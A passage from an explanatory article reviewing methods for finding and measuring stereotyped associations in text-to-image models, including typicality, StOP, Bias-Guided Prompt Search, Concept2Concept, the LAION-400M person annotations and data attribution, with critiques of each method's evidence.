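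Here c is a prompt with the label, such as "A Google streetview image of Thailand", and ∅ is the same prompt without it, "A Google streetview image". The squared error exists at every position in the latent, so the researchers can average it over a small patch. Some invented numbers for one street photograph show how it works:

| Patch | Error without the country | Error with "Thailand" | Typicality |
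|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Sky | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Delivery van | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The pole is typical of Thailand. The sky has the lowest error but provides no information about the country, and the label makes the van slightly harder to predict.

The researchers keep the five most typical non-overlapping patches from each image, then the 1,000 most typical of these across the whole set. They group these patches into 32 clusters by visual similarity and rank the clusters by median typicality. This way, they don't have to list candidate attributes in advance.

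| Dataset | Images | Label | Examples of typical elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10,130 | Decade, 1920s–1990s | Running boards in the 1920s, large side grilles in the 1930s |
| Portraits | 24,874 | Decade, 19th–21st century | Aviator goggles in the 1920s, military caps in the 1940s, changing shapes of glasses |
| Street views | 344,224 | Ten countries | American mailboxes, Japanese electricity warning signs, Thai bollards |
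| Places | 1,803,460 | 365 kinds of scene | The backboard and shot clock of a basketball court |

The method also picked out printing or scanning marks on old photographs and processing errors in street views. These flaws help predict the label, so an association between a country and a visual detail can come from how people collected the photographs.

Typicality measures how distinctive an attribute is, not how common it is. Aviator goggles can be typical of the 1920s even though few people wore them then, because hardly anyone wore them in other decades. Suppose that turbans appear in 2% of images captioned "Iranian" and 0.1% of all images, while beards appear in 34% and 17%, respectively. The caption makes turbans 20 times as likely and beards only twice as likely, so turbans should be far more typical. In the idealized version of guidance, the same ratios determine how much more often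 each attribute appears. With w = 1, turbans would go from 2% to 29% of the images and beards from 34% to 56%. An attribute with high typicality may therefore be prone to exaggeration, even if it is rare in the training data.

### The original model or a fine-tuned one

For the published typicality results, Siglidis and colleagues *fine-tuned* Stable Diffusion 1.5, or trained it further, separately on the cars, portraits, street views and places they were examining. The results therefore summarize those collections and do not show what the original Stable Diffusion associates with Thailand.

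Fine-tuning changed the results considerably. On chest X-rays, for example, the researchers compared the typicality of disease names with regions that experts had marked. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the two matched, rose from 3.2% before fine-tuning to 9.6% after.

The original model's results are more interesting for studying stereotypes than the fine-tuned model's. In one test, Siglidis and colleagues used an image-editing method to turn a French street view into a Thai one. The original model turned the road into a river and erased the utility poles, while the fine-tuned model kept the road and the poles. The researchers attribute the river to biases in the original model's data and treat it as a problem to remove. Although this is only one picture, the river looks like the kind of association this field is trying to find.

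The formula doesn't require fine-tuning, and others have applied similar measures to unmodified models. Krojer and colleagues took photographs representing two social groups and measured how much pleasant words ("joy", "trust") and unpleasant ones ("corrupt", "vulgar") lowered the loss. They report the difference between the groups as an effect size, where zero means no difference. For Americans compared with Arabs, it was 0.90 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.63 in version 2.1, both in favor of Americans. For Christians compared with Muslims, it was 1.06 and 0.94. These effect sizes measure associations with pleasantness rather than with a visible attribute.

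*DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) used the denoising loss of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to measure how much information an occupation shares with a gender. If "doctor" already gives the model much of the information that "male" would, the two words are partly redundant. The study paired 188 occupations with "male" and "female" and scaled the overlap from 0 to 1. For "doctor", the overlap was 0.87 with "male" and 0.09 with "female". For "babysitter" it was 0.24 and 0.53, and for "judge" the two were nearly equal, at 0.30 and 0.29.

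The ranking looks plausible, but the numbers are not shares of men and women in generated images, because the prompts name a gender. The calculation also takes each word's probability from BERT, a separate language model, so some of the pattern may come from BERT. Zawar and colleagues interpret the lower average for "female" (0.19, compared with 0.29 for "male") as a significant bias against generating women in any occupation. That claim is too strong, because their own results for "babysitter" and "teacher" show the opposite.

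### What the loss overlooks, and newer models

The loss has biases of its own. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared Stable Diffusion 2, choosing captions by their denoising loss, with a version of CLIP that has the same text encoder. The loss was much more sensitive than CLIP to large objects and to the background. This is unsurprising, because the loss adds up errors over the whole image and the background takes up a lot of it. In Conceptor, a hospital corridor could therefore count for more than a small mark on a forehead, so a missing token is weak evidence that there is no association.

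Looking at individual regions helps but doesn't always show which object a word affected. Fathi and colleagues gave the model a picture of a carrot and an eggplant with prompts about the carrot's color, then mapped where a single denoising step would change the picture. The largest changes were on the eggplant. When they used images with unnatural colors, the changes moved to the carrot. Their explanation is that the word "carrot" already implies orange, so the color word has its effect elsewhere. Similarly, if "Iranian" already implies a beard, adding "bearded" to the prompt may mostly change something else in the picture.

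Conceptor and typicality date from the era of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and later work has so far carried over parts of them. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) uses the loss to match captions with images in Stable Diffusion 3. That model predicts a velocity instead of noise, so the loss measures the error in the velocity. Typicality could also use the velocity error.

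A newer model doesn't necessarily give better measurements, however. SDXL scored below Stable Diffusion 2.1 on nearly all of Krojer and colleagues' matching tasks, although they had expected it to do better. They couldn't say whether the flaw was in SDXL or in the method.

*ConceptAttention* (2025) also makes maps like those of typicality, for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. It adds tokens for chosen words to the joint attention layers without changing the image, then compares their vectors with those of the image patches. The words needn't appear in the prompt, so a researcher could map "turban" in an image generated from "a photo of an Iranian person". The map would show where the model represents a turban, but not whether "Iranian" makes that region easier to predict, which typicality would test.

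FLUX.1-dev builds guidance into its predictions, so a difference in loss probably no longer gives a clean estimate of how much more likely the prompt makes an image. Conceptor would also need a separate pseudo-token for each of FLUX.1's two text encoders, CLIP and T5, because they divide text into different tokens. A prompt made of ordinary words avoids this tokenization problem, since both encoders can process it.

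## Recovering associations by searching for prompts

Conceptor finds its words using the image model's own denoising loss. A simpler approach is to search for the text that best describes the finished pictures. Dehdashtian and colleagues do this with StOP (Stereotypes from Optimized Prompts), the discovery method in OASIS, which they tried on FLUX.1 for three nationalities. StOP can find attributes missing from ChatGPT's list.

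### StOP: the caption closest to a cluster

The pictures of one nationality don't all share the same stereotypes, so StOP first sorts them into clusters by the CLIP vectors of the faces. The researchers then look at the clusters and pick those with an obvious stereotype. For a chosen cluster of images I₁ to Iₙ, StOP searches for the caption

s* = argmax_s (1/n) Σ cos(E_T(s), E_I(Iᵢ))

where E_T and E_I are CLIP's text and image encoders. The language model Llama 3.1 supplies ways to continue the words "This is a photo of". Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring continuations at each step instead of committing to one. The search adds only two tokens to the opening words, and StOP returns a handful of top captions.

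If t is the caption's CLIP vector and vᵢ the vector of image i, all scaled to length one, the average similarity is

(1/n) Σ t·vᵢ = t·m, with m = (1/n) Σ vᵢ

StOP looks for the caption closest to the cluster's average vector. It can't distinguish an attribute that is prominent in half of the images from one that is faint in all of them. It also doesn't compare the cluster with other pictures, whereas typicality subtracts the loss without the label. A word that CLIP matches well with almost any portrait could therefore score highly.

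| Nationality | Published captions, after "This is a photo of" |
|---|---|
| Iranian | "Imam", "reb" and "Sheikh", each preceded by one or two Devanagari characters |
| Mexican | "brero mayor", "bero Garcia", "brero pastor" |
| American | "EO Democrat", ":border counselor", ":border ambassador" |

"Imam" and "Sheikh" fit the Iranian cluster, whose average face shows an old man with a long beard and a turban. "Brero" is the end of "sombrero". The American captions suggest politics and public office, and the average of that cluster has a blurred American flag in the background. "Border" is weak evidence that FLUX.1 connects Americans with a national border, because the colon in front of it looks like a scrap of computer code from Llama's vocabulary.

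Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute the stray characters to vernacular languages, but Devanagari is the script of Hindi and Nepali, and Persian uses a form of the Arabic script. The formula has no term for readable language, so any token that raises the CLIP score can stay in the caption, whatever it means.

As a check, the researchers gave one caption per nationality back to FLUX.1 and inspected the results. The new images resembled those from the nationality prompts, and the ones for Americans again contained the flag. The researchers don't report a similarity score or count the turbans. All three Iranian captions contain Devanagari characters, and even a single look-alike letter from another script can shift the apparent culture of an image, so a fairer check would use "Imam" alone.

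### CLIP's associations or the generator's?

Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that FLUX.1 internally associates nationalities with these attributes. They call an association internal if a prompt with the attribute can produce images equivalent to those from a prompt with the concept. This definition concerns the model's outputs, and StOP doesn't use FLUX.1's activations. It would return the same captions for the same images from any source.

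The words may also come from CLIP's associations. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), earlier research found that CLIP matched images of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut". *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites evidence that CLIPScore, which is essentially what StOP maximizes, may give higher scores to gendered wording even where it is inappropriate.

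*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) shows such associations without an image generator. The researchers adjusted the image itself until CLIP matched it with a given text. They did this 100 times for "A successful student in university", and a second CLIP model classified all 100 images as men. The second model may share the first one's bias, so the true figure could be lower.

FLUX.1 may well have the same associations, since it uses a version of CLIP as one of its text encoders. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that earlier studies found social biases in CLIP, including biases about religion and occupation, and that these spread to text-to-image models. StOP can't distinguish associations that both models have from those that only CLIP has. In the Iranian case, the picture shows a man in a turban, but nothing visible shows that he is an imam, so that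 identification comes from CLIP.

Even if CLIP were a perfect judge, regenerating the images would show only that the caption is *sufficient* to produce them. A model that follows prompts well can redraw almost any picture from an accurate description, whether or not that description played a part in making the original. When FLUX.1 draws a man in a turban for "Imam", this mostly shows that it has learned what the word means. It doesn't show that "Iranian" produces turbans through an association with "Imam" or a similar concept.

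The choice of clusters adds to the problem. The researchers chose a cluster of turbaned men because its stereotype was already obvious. More than half of the Iranians that FLUX.1 generates have no turban, so a caption for that cluster leaves most of them out.

Several controls would help:

- Run StOP on real photographs of Iranians, most of whom wear no turban. If "Imam" still comes out on top, the word comes from CLIP.
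- Generate old men with beards and turbans from a prompt with no nationality. If the captions are the same, StOP is describing the turban, and the only evidence about "Iranian" is how often turbans appear.
- Search for the caption that best separates Iranians from other nationalities, by replacing m with the difference between their average vectors. This would remove words that fit any portrait.
- Publish captions for every cluster, with the cluster's size.

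Dehdashtian and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may be biased about ethnicity and suggest replacing it as better models appear. Replacing it would improve accuracy, but a newer model could share many of the same associations, so the photographs would be a more informative test.

### Bias-Guided Prompt Search

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, also combine a language model with beam search, but they score the candidates with the image model's activations instead of CLIP. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS), works in the opposite direction from StOP. It starts with an attribute, such as "male", and looks for readable prompts that produce it without naming it. The objective for attribute a and prompt s is

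J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ log[(1/K) Σ P(A = a | zᵢ, s)]

P(s) is the probability that the language model Mistral 7B assigns to the prompt s after an instruction not to mention gender. This term keeps the text natural. The second term is the average probability of the attribute over K samples of noise zᵢ, and λ is its weight.

That probability comes from linear probes, one per denoising step, on the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net. The search goes as follows:

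1. Mistral continues "A photo of a person working as a" with possible next tokens, which gives about 100 candidate prompts.
2. The U-Net processes each candidate with ten samples of noise, about halfway through generation, and the probe estimates how likely each unfinished image is to show a man.
3. BGPS keeps the ten prompts with the highest J and extends them again, up to 20 tokens.

This takes 20,000 passes through the U-Net, or about 2.4 minutes per prompt on an H100 processor. That estimate doesn't quite match the published algorithm, in which the first 25 denoising steps run separately for each candidate, guided by that candidate. The estimate assumes that those steps run only once and that each candidate then guides a single step. Under that assumption, the score would measure how the words alter a half-finished image of a person, whose gender may already be determined. The researchers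 report that changing the step made little difference.

The evaluation of BGPS started with 100 prompts per method. A language model helped remove those that revealed the gender, and each remaining prompt was used to generate ten images. A separate classifier labeled the images, so the results don't depend on the probe. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of men when the target was men, then the percentage of women when the target was women. Mistral on its own had no target, so its two numbers describe the same set of prompts. For BGPS, the table shows results for the best setting of λ.

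| Image model | Mistral alone | Mistral told to bias subtly | BGPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69 / 27 | 85 / 46 | 91 / 66 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 68 / 28 | 91 / 44 | 90 / 64 |
| SDXL | 73 / 25 | 90 / 50 | 95 / 83 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 51 / 31 | 79 / 47 | 71 / 36 |
| FLUX | 55 / 42 | 81 / 68 | 68 / 53 |

On the three older models, BGPS is clearly better than simply asking Mistral for a biased prompt at finding prompts that produce women, but it adds little for men. On the two diffusion transformers, asking Mistral worked better for both. Plitsis and colleagues could use only one noise sample per candidate on these two models, instead of ten, which may explain the weak result. Still, there is no evidence yet that using the internal signal reveals anything about these models that asking Mistral would not.

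Some of the prompts also give away the gender, or nearly do. At λ = 100 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 16–17% of the prompts revealed the gender and had to be discarded. For women on SDXL, the share was 36% at the best setting. PEZ, the gradient-based method, did far worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 94% for men and 100% for women. One published example describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and another puts an engineer in a red dress with a pearl.

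The more interesting finds are words that shift the gender of the people shown without implying a gender. "Artist" produced 58% men, and adding "focusing intently" raised that to 79%. Words such as "screens" and "saxophone" were associated with men, and "library", "garden" and "cozy" with women. The share of Black people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images rose from 10% with human-written prompts to 27% with BGPS prompts, which included a jazz musician with a saxophone and, more disturbingly, a "violent crime suspect in a police precinct".

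Results for individual prompts are less reliable than the averages. The prompt for a medical professional with a lab coat and a stethoscope is in the male-biasing list, with 67% men in its images, while the one with a lab coat and a clipboard is in the female-biasing list, with 30%. These percentages look like 6 of 9 images and 3 of 10. If both prompts were equally likely to produce men, a gap this large in this direction would still occur about one time in eight. The prompt for a violinist in a sunlit studio is in both the female-biasing list and the balanced list.

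### What the prompts say about origin

BGPS avoids the objection about CLIP during the search, but its probes don't locate the association either. The middle block receives the encoded prompt, so a probe there would detect "male" whether the association came from the text encoder or the U-Net. In practice, the probe uses little compute to predict what the finished picture will show.

The BGPS results show how added details affect the images, rather than what the model produces from a neutral prompt. In a run that fixed the occupation, adding details raised the share of women among engineers from 21% to 68%, and the share of men among nurses from 40% to 61%. To test whether "focusing intently" suggests a man, one could add the phrase to prompts for many occupations, keep the seeds the same and count again. Mistral's own stereotypes also influence which words the search tries, because P(s)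 favors text to which Mistral assigns a high probability.

The most useful evidence about origin comes from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose text encoder other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. Human-written occupation prompts gave 49% men, but BGPS prompts gave 76% and Mistral's deliberately biased prompts gave 73%. Retraining on occupations had apparently left other words, such as "screens" and "focusing", associated with men. This suggests that the association involves many words and not only the names of jobs. BGPS was less effective for women, reaching only 42%, below the 51% from the human-written prompts.

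If several image models react to the same prompt in the same way, shared training data become a more plausible explanation than a quirk of one network. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, tested this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most biased prompts and has a language model vary them. For each prompt, the language model also writes 15 more specific versions, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor". CLIP then compares these with 15 images. With S for the table of similarities, the score is

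½ [Q(best image for each text) + Q(best text for each image)] / mean(S)

where Q picks the fourth-lowest of the 15 values. A low score means more bias, because some plausible versions of the scene have no matching image.

Each of the four image models scored lowest on the prompts found for it but also scored fairly low on the other models' prompts, which fits a shared source. But the same language model wrote all the prompts and the same CLIP scored all the images, so part of the agreement could come from those two models. The score also depends on which model computes it. On portraits of professions, its rank correlation with the gender imbalance in US labor statistics was 0.72 with CLIP and 0.63 with SigLIP, a similar model. Cohen and colleagues chose CLIP for its higher correlation and acknowledge that they can detect only features CLIP is sensitive to. A high correlation doesn't prove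 that the score is accurate, because if CLIP matched any picture of a mechanic with "a male mechanic", this stereotype would also push the score toward the statistics.

### Concept2Concept: counting whatever appears

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, do without a search. Their framework, Concept2Concept, generates many images from chosen prompts and lists everything that a detector finds in them. They call the detected things concepts, but most are attributes in the sense used here, such as "woman", "hat" or "wheelchair". For a prompt t, the probability of attribute A is

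p(A | t) = ∫ p(A | x) p_G(x | t) dx

where p_G(x | t) is the generator's distribution of images x. In practice this is the share of images in which the detector reports A. The default detector, Florence-2, writes a caption for the image and then marks where each thing in the caption is, so nobody has to list attributes in advance.

A second measure shows how much an attribute's frequency depends on the prompt. It is the standard deviation of p(A | t) across prompts, divided by the average. An attribute that appears in 30% of the images for each of three prompts scores 0, while one that appears in 90% for the first prompt and never for the others has the same average but scores 1.4.

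In a test with a fast version of SDXL, the prompts described a young, middle-aged or old person jogging, sprinting or running. "Woman" appeared in about 60% of the jogging images and "man" in about 80% of the running images, although "jogging" and "running" mean nearly the same thing. For "a person with a disability", almost every image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 contained a wheelchair. For "a limb difference", the detector reported shorts and sticks. The sticks were branch-like objects, perhaps meant as crutches, and would be hard to think of beforehand.

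The framework also found words that the model associated with the wrong thing. In a public set of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt for a turnstile produced pictures of the band Turnstile, and the prompt for a redbone, a breed of dog, produced people. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of generated images ranked by users, Abdel Magid and colleagues found naked or sexualized women in preferred images for prompts such as "An asian woman". They also found child sexual abuse material, and the creators took the dataset offline. Pick-a-Pic combines images from several models with users' rankings, so these results can't be attributed to any one model.

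Unlike StOP, Concept2Concept shows how often each attribute appears and where it is in the image. A reader can check a box around a hat more easily than the word "Imam". Concept2Concept still works only from the model's outputs, and it relies on a detector where StOP relies on CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran five detectors on roughly 3,000 images and got visibly different lists, even from two detectors that received the same captions. They preferred Florence-2 partly because it listed the largest number of different things, but a longer list can also contain more mistakes.

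Their attempt to reproduce two earlier studies of professions shows how large the measurement error can be. They found 28% women where the first study had reported 31%, but 20% where the second had reported 32%. They attributed the second gap to images in which no person was detectable. However, their detector still answered the question "What is this person's gender?" for every image, so some of the images counted as men may not have shown a person.

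## Counting associations in the training data: the LAION-400M study

Concept2Concept counts what appears in generated images. If an association comes from the training data, it should also show up in similar counts of the training images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labeled the people in a public collection of about 400 million web images. Each image comes with its *alt-text*, the description a web page stores with a picture, which serves as the caption in training. The researchers compared their counts with the pictures Stable Diffusion generates. They studied gender, race and words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", but did not count turbans or beards.

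### Labeling 200 million people

LAION-400M is a list of links, and some images had disappeared by the time the team downloaded them in September 2022. The team recovered about 376 million image-text pairs, or 90.7% of the original. They used an object detector, YOLO11, to draw a box around each person. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender is hard to judge in them, and kept 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. When an annotator checked 200 images, the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. In another 10%, the detector had drawn a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

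There were too many people to label by hand, so the team trained classifiers on labels from other models. For gender, they used three vision-language models to label 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers kept 25,000 boxes per label, and the three models agreed on nearly all of these. They used most of these boxes to train a smaller classifier, which then labeled the whole collection.

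The classifier was right for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. These were easier than average, because the three models had agreed on them. On two other datasets with human labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%. Two people also labeled 648 images, and the classifier never labeled someone a man when they had chosen woman, or the reverse. When a person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear", the classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing.

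Race was harder to label. To find enough examples for seven categories, the researchers searched the captions for country names and related terms and sampled a million boxes per category. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the boxes in the "Black" sample but only 2.7% in the "Latino" sample.

They measured the reliability of the race labels with Cohen's kappa:

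κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person and 0.654 between the two people, so the classifier agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. But these judgments concern appearance, not how people identify, and they differ a good deal between raters. White, Latino and Middle Eastern people were often confused with one another, as were East Asian and Southeast Asian people.

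The team's choice of training examples may also have built stereotypes into the labels. If the three models classified an Iranian in a business suit as White, the team excluded that box, but it probably kept one showing an Iranian in a turban. The classifier could then treat traditional dress as evidence that someone is Middle Eastern, which would make any count of how "Middle Eastern" people dress in LAION-400M partly circular.

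### Who appears, and with which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half are labeled "unclear" for race. The classifier mistakenly gives White people this label more often than others, so the real share of White people is probably higher.

For crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words such as "burglar", "fraud" and "arrest". They then compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share:

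Δ = (share with crime words / usual share) − 1

| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

So people labeled Middle Eastern are about three times as common as usual in images with these captions. Because the changes are relative, White people would still outnumber Black people about two to one in such images (4 × 0.78 / 1.51 ≈ 2.1). A model that reproduced these shares would draw more White than Black people for a crime-related prompt, though fewer White people than usual.

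A crime word in a caption doesn't mean the person in the picture is a criminal. "Arrest" could accompany a photo of a police officer, and the list includes "battery", which will also turn up in captions about phones. But models train on these same loosely matched captions and pictures, so even a photo of a lawyer in a fraud case may teach a model to connect "fraud" with the lawyer's appearance.

The tone of the captions also differed. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. A hate-speech classifier gave the opposite result for gender, with more hateful captions for images of women. Many of the high scores came from sexual content.

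### Topics tied to each group

To find themes without choosing them in advance, the researchers had another model, InternVL3-8B, describe each person and the setting. They turned the descriptions into vectors and trained sparse autoencoders on them. Each feature received names from a list of 2,392 topics, and the team then calculated the *pointwise mutual information* between a group i and a topic t:

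PMI(i, t) = log [P(i, t) / (P(i) P(t))]

The value is zero if the group and the topic occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often.

| Group | Men: strongly tied topics | Women: strongly tied topics |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | anime, video games, martial arts | anime, Chinese culture, school |
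| Latino | bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | motorcycle racing, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| South Asian | kabaddi (a contact sport), cricket, Bollywood | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labor | markets, fruits and vegetables, natural medicine |
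| White | men's health, ice hockey, aging | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

As with typicality, a high PMI means that a topic is distinctive, not that it is common. Firearms have a PMI of 1.40 for Middle Eastern men. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the two occur together about four times as often as chance predicts, but this could still be a small share of the images.

Some topics are artifacts of the naming step. "Java (programming language)" appears for Southeast Asians because of the island of Java. "Desserts" ranks high for Middle Eastern men and probably stands for deserts. The sport of curling ranks second for Black women, perhaps because the descriptions mention curly hair. The researchers could not explain "volcanic eruption", which ranks third.

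Stable Diffusion never trained on these descriptions, so they are evidence about the images, not about the captions the model learned from. They could still be used to check the association between "Iranian" and turbans directly, by counting how many of the new descriptions mention a turban among images whose original caption contains "Iranian". The study doesn't include this count, which would avoid the race classifier.

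### Comparing the data with generated images

The researchers tested whether associations carry over from the data to the model, but only for gender. They took words for kinds of people from two earlier studies and calculated, both for the data and for the model's output, the percentage of each word's images that show women. For the data, they used all images that have the word in the caption and show only women or only men. For the model, they gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and kept the images that show exactly one person of clear gender. They stopped once they had kept 100 images or generated 500.

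They kept only words that appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other. The correlation between the two percentages was 0.80 for both versions of Stable Diffusion. R², the square of the correlation, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

A similar test on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M measured how much closer each word's vector is to photographs of women than to photographs of men. In the main results, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the photographs used, and was highest for photographs from LAION-400M itself.

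Both percentages are imperfect measures. A caption with the word "teacher" might advertise a gift for teachers, and the person pictured might be a model, not a teacher. The researchers used InternVL3-2B both to label the generated images and to help train the classifier for the real ones, so shared errors could raise the correlation. Gender labels are accurate enough that this effect is probably small.

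### What "60–70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarize these results by writing that a straight-line fit to the counts predicts "60–70% of gender bias" in both kinds of model. This percentage describes how well a straight line fits the points on a graph, not how much of the bias the data cause.

Each point is a word, with the share of women in the data (x) on one axis and the share in the generated images (y) on the other. The best straight line gives a prediction ŷ = a + bx for each word, and

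R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of all the y values. An R² of 0.64 means that the line accounts for 64% of the variance *between words* in the generated images. The invented numbers below show how little this says about the size of the bias. Each cell gives the percentage of women.

| Word | Data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 30 | 10 | 5 | 48 |
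| Lawyer | 40 | 30 | 15 | 52 |
| Writer | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Teacher | 60 | 70 | 35 | 49 |
| Nurse | 70 | 90 | 45 | 51 |
| **R²** | | **1.00** | **1.00** | **0.09** |

Model A doubles every imbalance in the data. Model B's share of women is 25 percentage points below the data's share for every word. Both models fit a straight line perfectly, so both have an R² of 1. Model C has almost no bias, and its R² is close to zero. We need the line's slope b and intercept a to tell whether a model copies, exaggerates or shifts the shares in its data. An exact copy has b = 1 and a = 0, while Model A has b = 2 and a = −50.

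The unexplained 36% can't measure amplification, because a model that exaggerates every imbalance by the same factor, like Model A, leaves nothing unexplained. The researchers nevertheless conclude that a significant part of the bias comes from more complicated effects of the data or from amplification by the models. Some of the 36% must also be noise, since with 100 images per word, a true share of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

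R² also depends on the choice of words. For CLIP, it was lower on the list with more adjectives and other general terms. In another test, all of the 59 crime words except "felony" leaned male in both the data and CLIP, yet the correlation was low. The data predicted the direction of the bias well, but not which crime words leaned male the most.

Most importantly, R² doesn't show how much of the bias would disappear if the training images were balanced. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) describes a small experiment that trained an image model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among both the nurses and the philosophers, but with biased text vectors. The model still produced more female than male nurses and more male than female philosophers. The pictures were only 64 × 64 pixels and some didn't show a person, so the experiment is weak evidence of the size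 of the effect, but it suggests that balanced images are not always enough to remove bias. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a text encoder that OpenAI trained on a different set of web images. If that set has similar imbalances, some of the bias that LAION-400M predicts could come from the encoder.

The conference abstract of *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* states, in effect, that co-occurrences in the data "linearly explain" the bias, while the current abstract uses the more accurate "predicts".

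The relationship between the gender balance in the data and in Stable Diffusion's images is not quite linear. Girrbach and colleagues think it is S-shaped, with the model pushing moderate imbalances in the data toward all men or all women. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) also reports this tendency for deeper networks trained on data of known proportions. But a symmetrical S-curve can't explain why many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produce mostly men. More flexible curves raised R² by only one to three points.

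### A substitute dataset, and no result for race

Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, rather than LAION-400M. The researchers assume that words and genders go together in similar ways in both. They found a similar mix of people in CC12M, another collection of web images, which gives the assumption some support. Random differences between the two LAION collections would lower the correlation, so the correlation with the actual training data may be higher than 0.80.

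Systematic differences are a bigger problem for measuring amplification. Earlier research that Girrbach and colleagues cite found twice as much gender skew in CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, as in those trained on LAION-400M. If the imbalances in Stable Diffusion's actual training data are also larger, comparing the model with LAION-400M would overstate how much it amplifies them.

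The researchers also tried the test for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few images pair these words with people who aren't White. The +206% figure for Middle Eastern people and crime words therefore describes the captions, and the study doesn't show that Stable Diffusion reproduces the association. The study also didn't test for associations between a nationality and an item of clothing.

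### Tracing a picture to individual training images

A count can show that "nurse" is associated with women in the training data, but not which images led the model to learn that association. Researchers in *data attribution* try to find those images. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) calls a set of training images influential for a generated picture if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer produce it. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) points out that a picture can resemble a training image without depending on it, so finding similar images isn't enough.

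No published study appears to have traced a generated stereotype to individual training images. Researchers could try this with existing methods, but they have only tested those methods on other questions.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, reverse the problem. They adjust the model so that it "unlearns" the generated picture ẑ, then check which training images z it now handles worse:

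τ(ẑ, z) = L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₀)

L is the denoising loss, θ₀ is the original model and θ₋ is the adjusted one. They tested this on 110 pictures generated by a model trained on 100,000 images. For each picture, they removed the 4,000 training images with the highest scores and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated picture rose by 0.0107, compared with 0.0035 when they removed random images. Removing 500 random images raised the loss as much as removing 4,000, so that increase probably comes from the retraining itself.

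Scoring takes more than two hours per picture, so Wang and colleagues trained a fast search that approximates the scores in about 19 milliseconds. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and LAION-400M. Retraining that model to test the results was too expensive, so they could check only whether the fast search ranked the 100,000 closest matches for each picture in the same order as the slow method.

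For Stable Diffusion, the method's scores depended heavily on caption similarity, and a search that used only image features did much worse. For a picture of an Iranian in a turban, the method might therefore return images with "Iranian" in the caption whether or not they show turbans. The fast search also preserves only the order of the images, not the strength of their influence, so it can't show whether the turban depends on a dozen photographs or 100,000. Other methods have trouble estimating strength too. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that its estimates find relevant images but don't accurately predict how much the model changes after retraining without them.

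A stereotype probably depends on many images, so removing whole groups of images may be more useful. *GUDA* (2026) does this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a collection of 60 art styles. It makes the model unlearn one style at a time and, for 16 of the styles, compares the result with a model trained without that style. Images of one nationality could also be treated as a group, although they overlap with other images much more than images in one art style do.

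The closest study to the question here is by Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*. They asked how much each of 50 celebrities in the training data contributes to the diversity of the faces that a model generates. Their measure of contribution is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit. For contributor i out of n, it is

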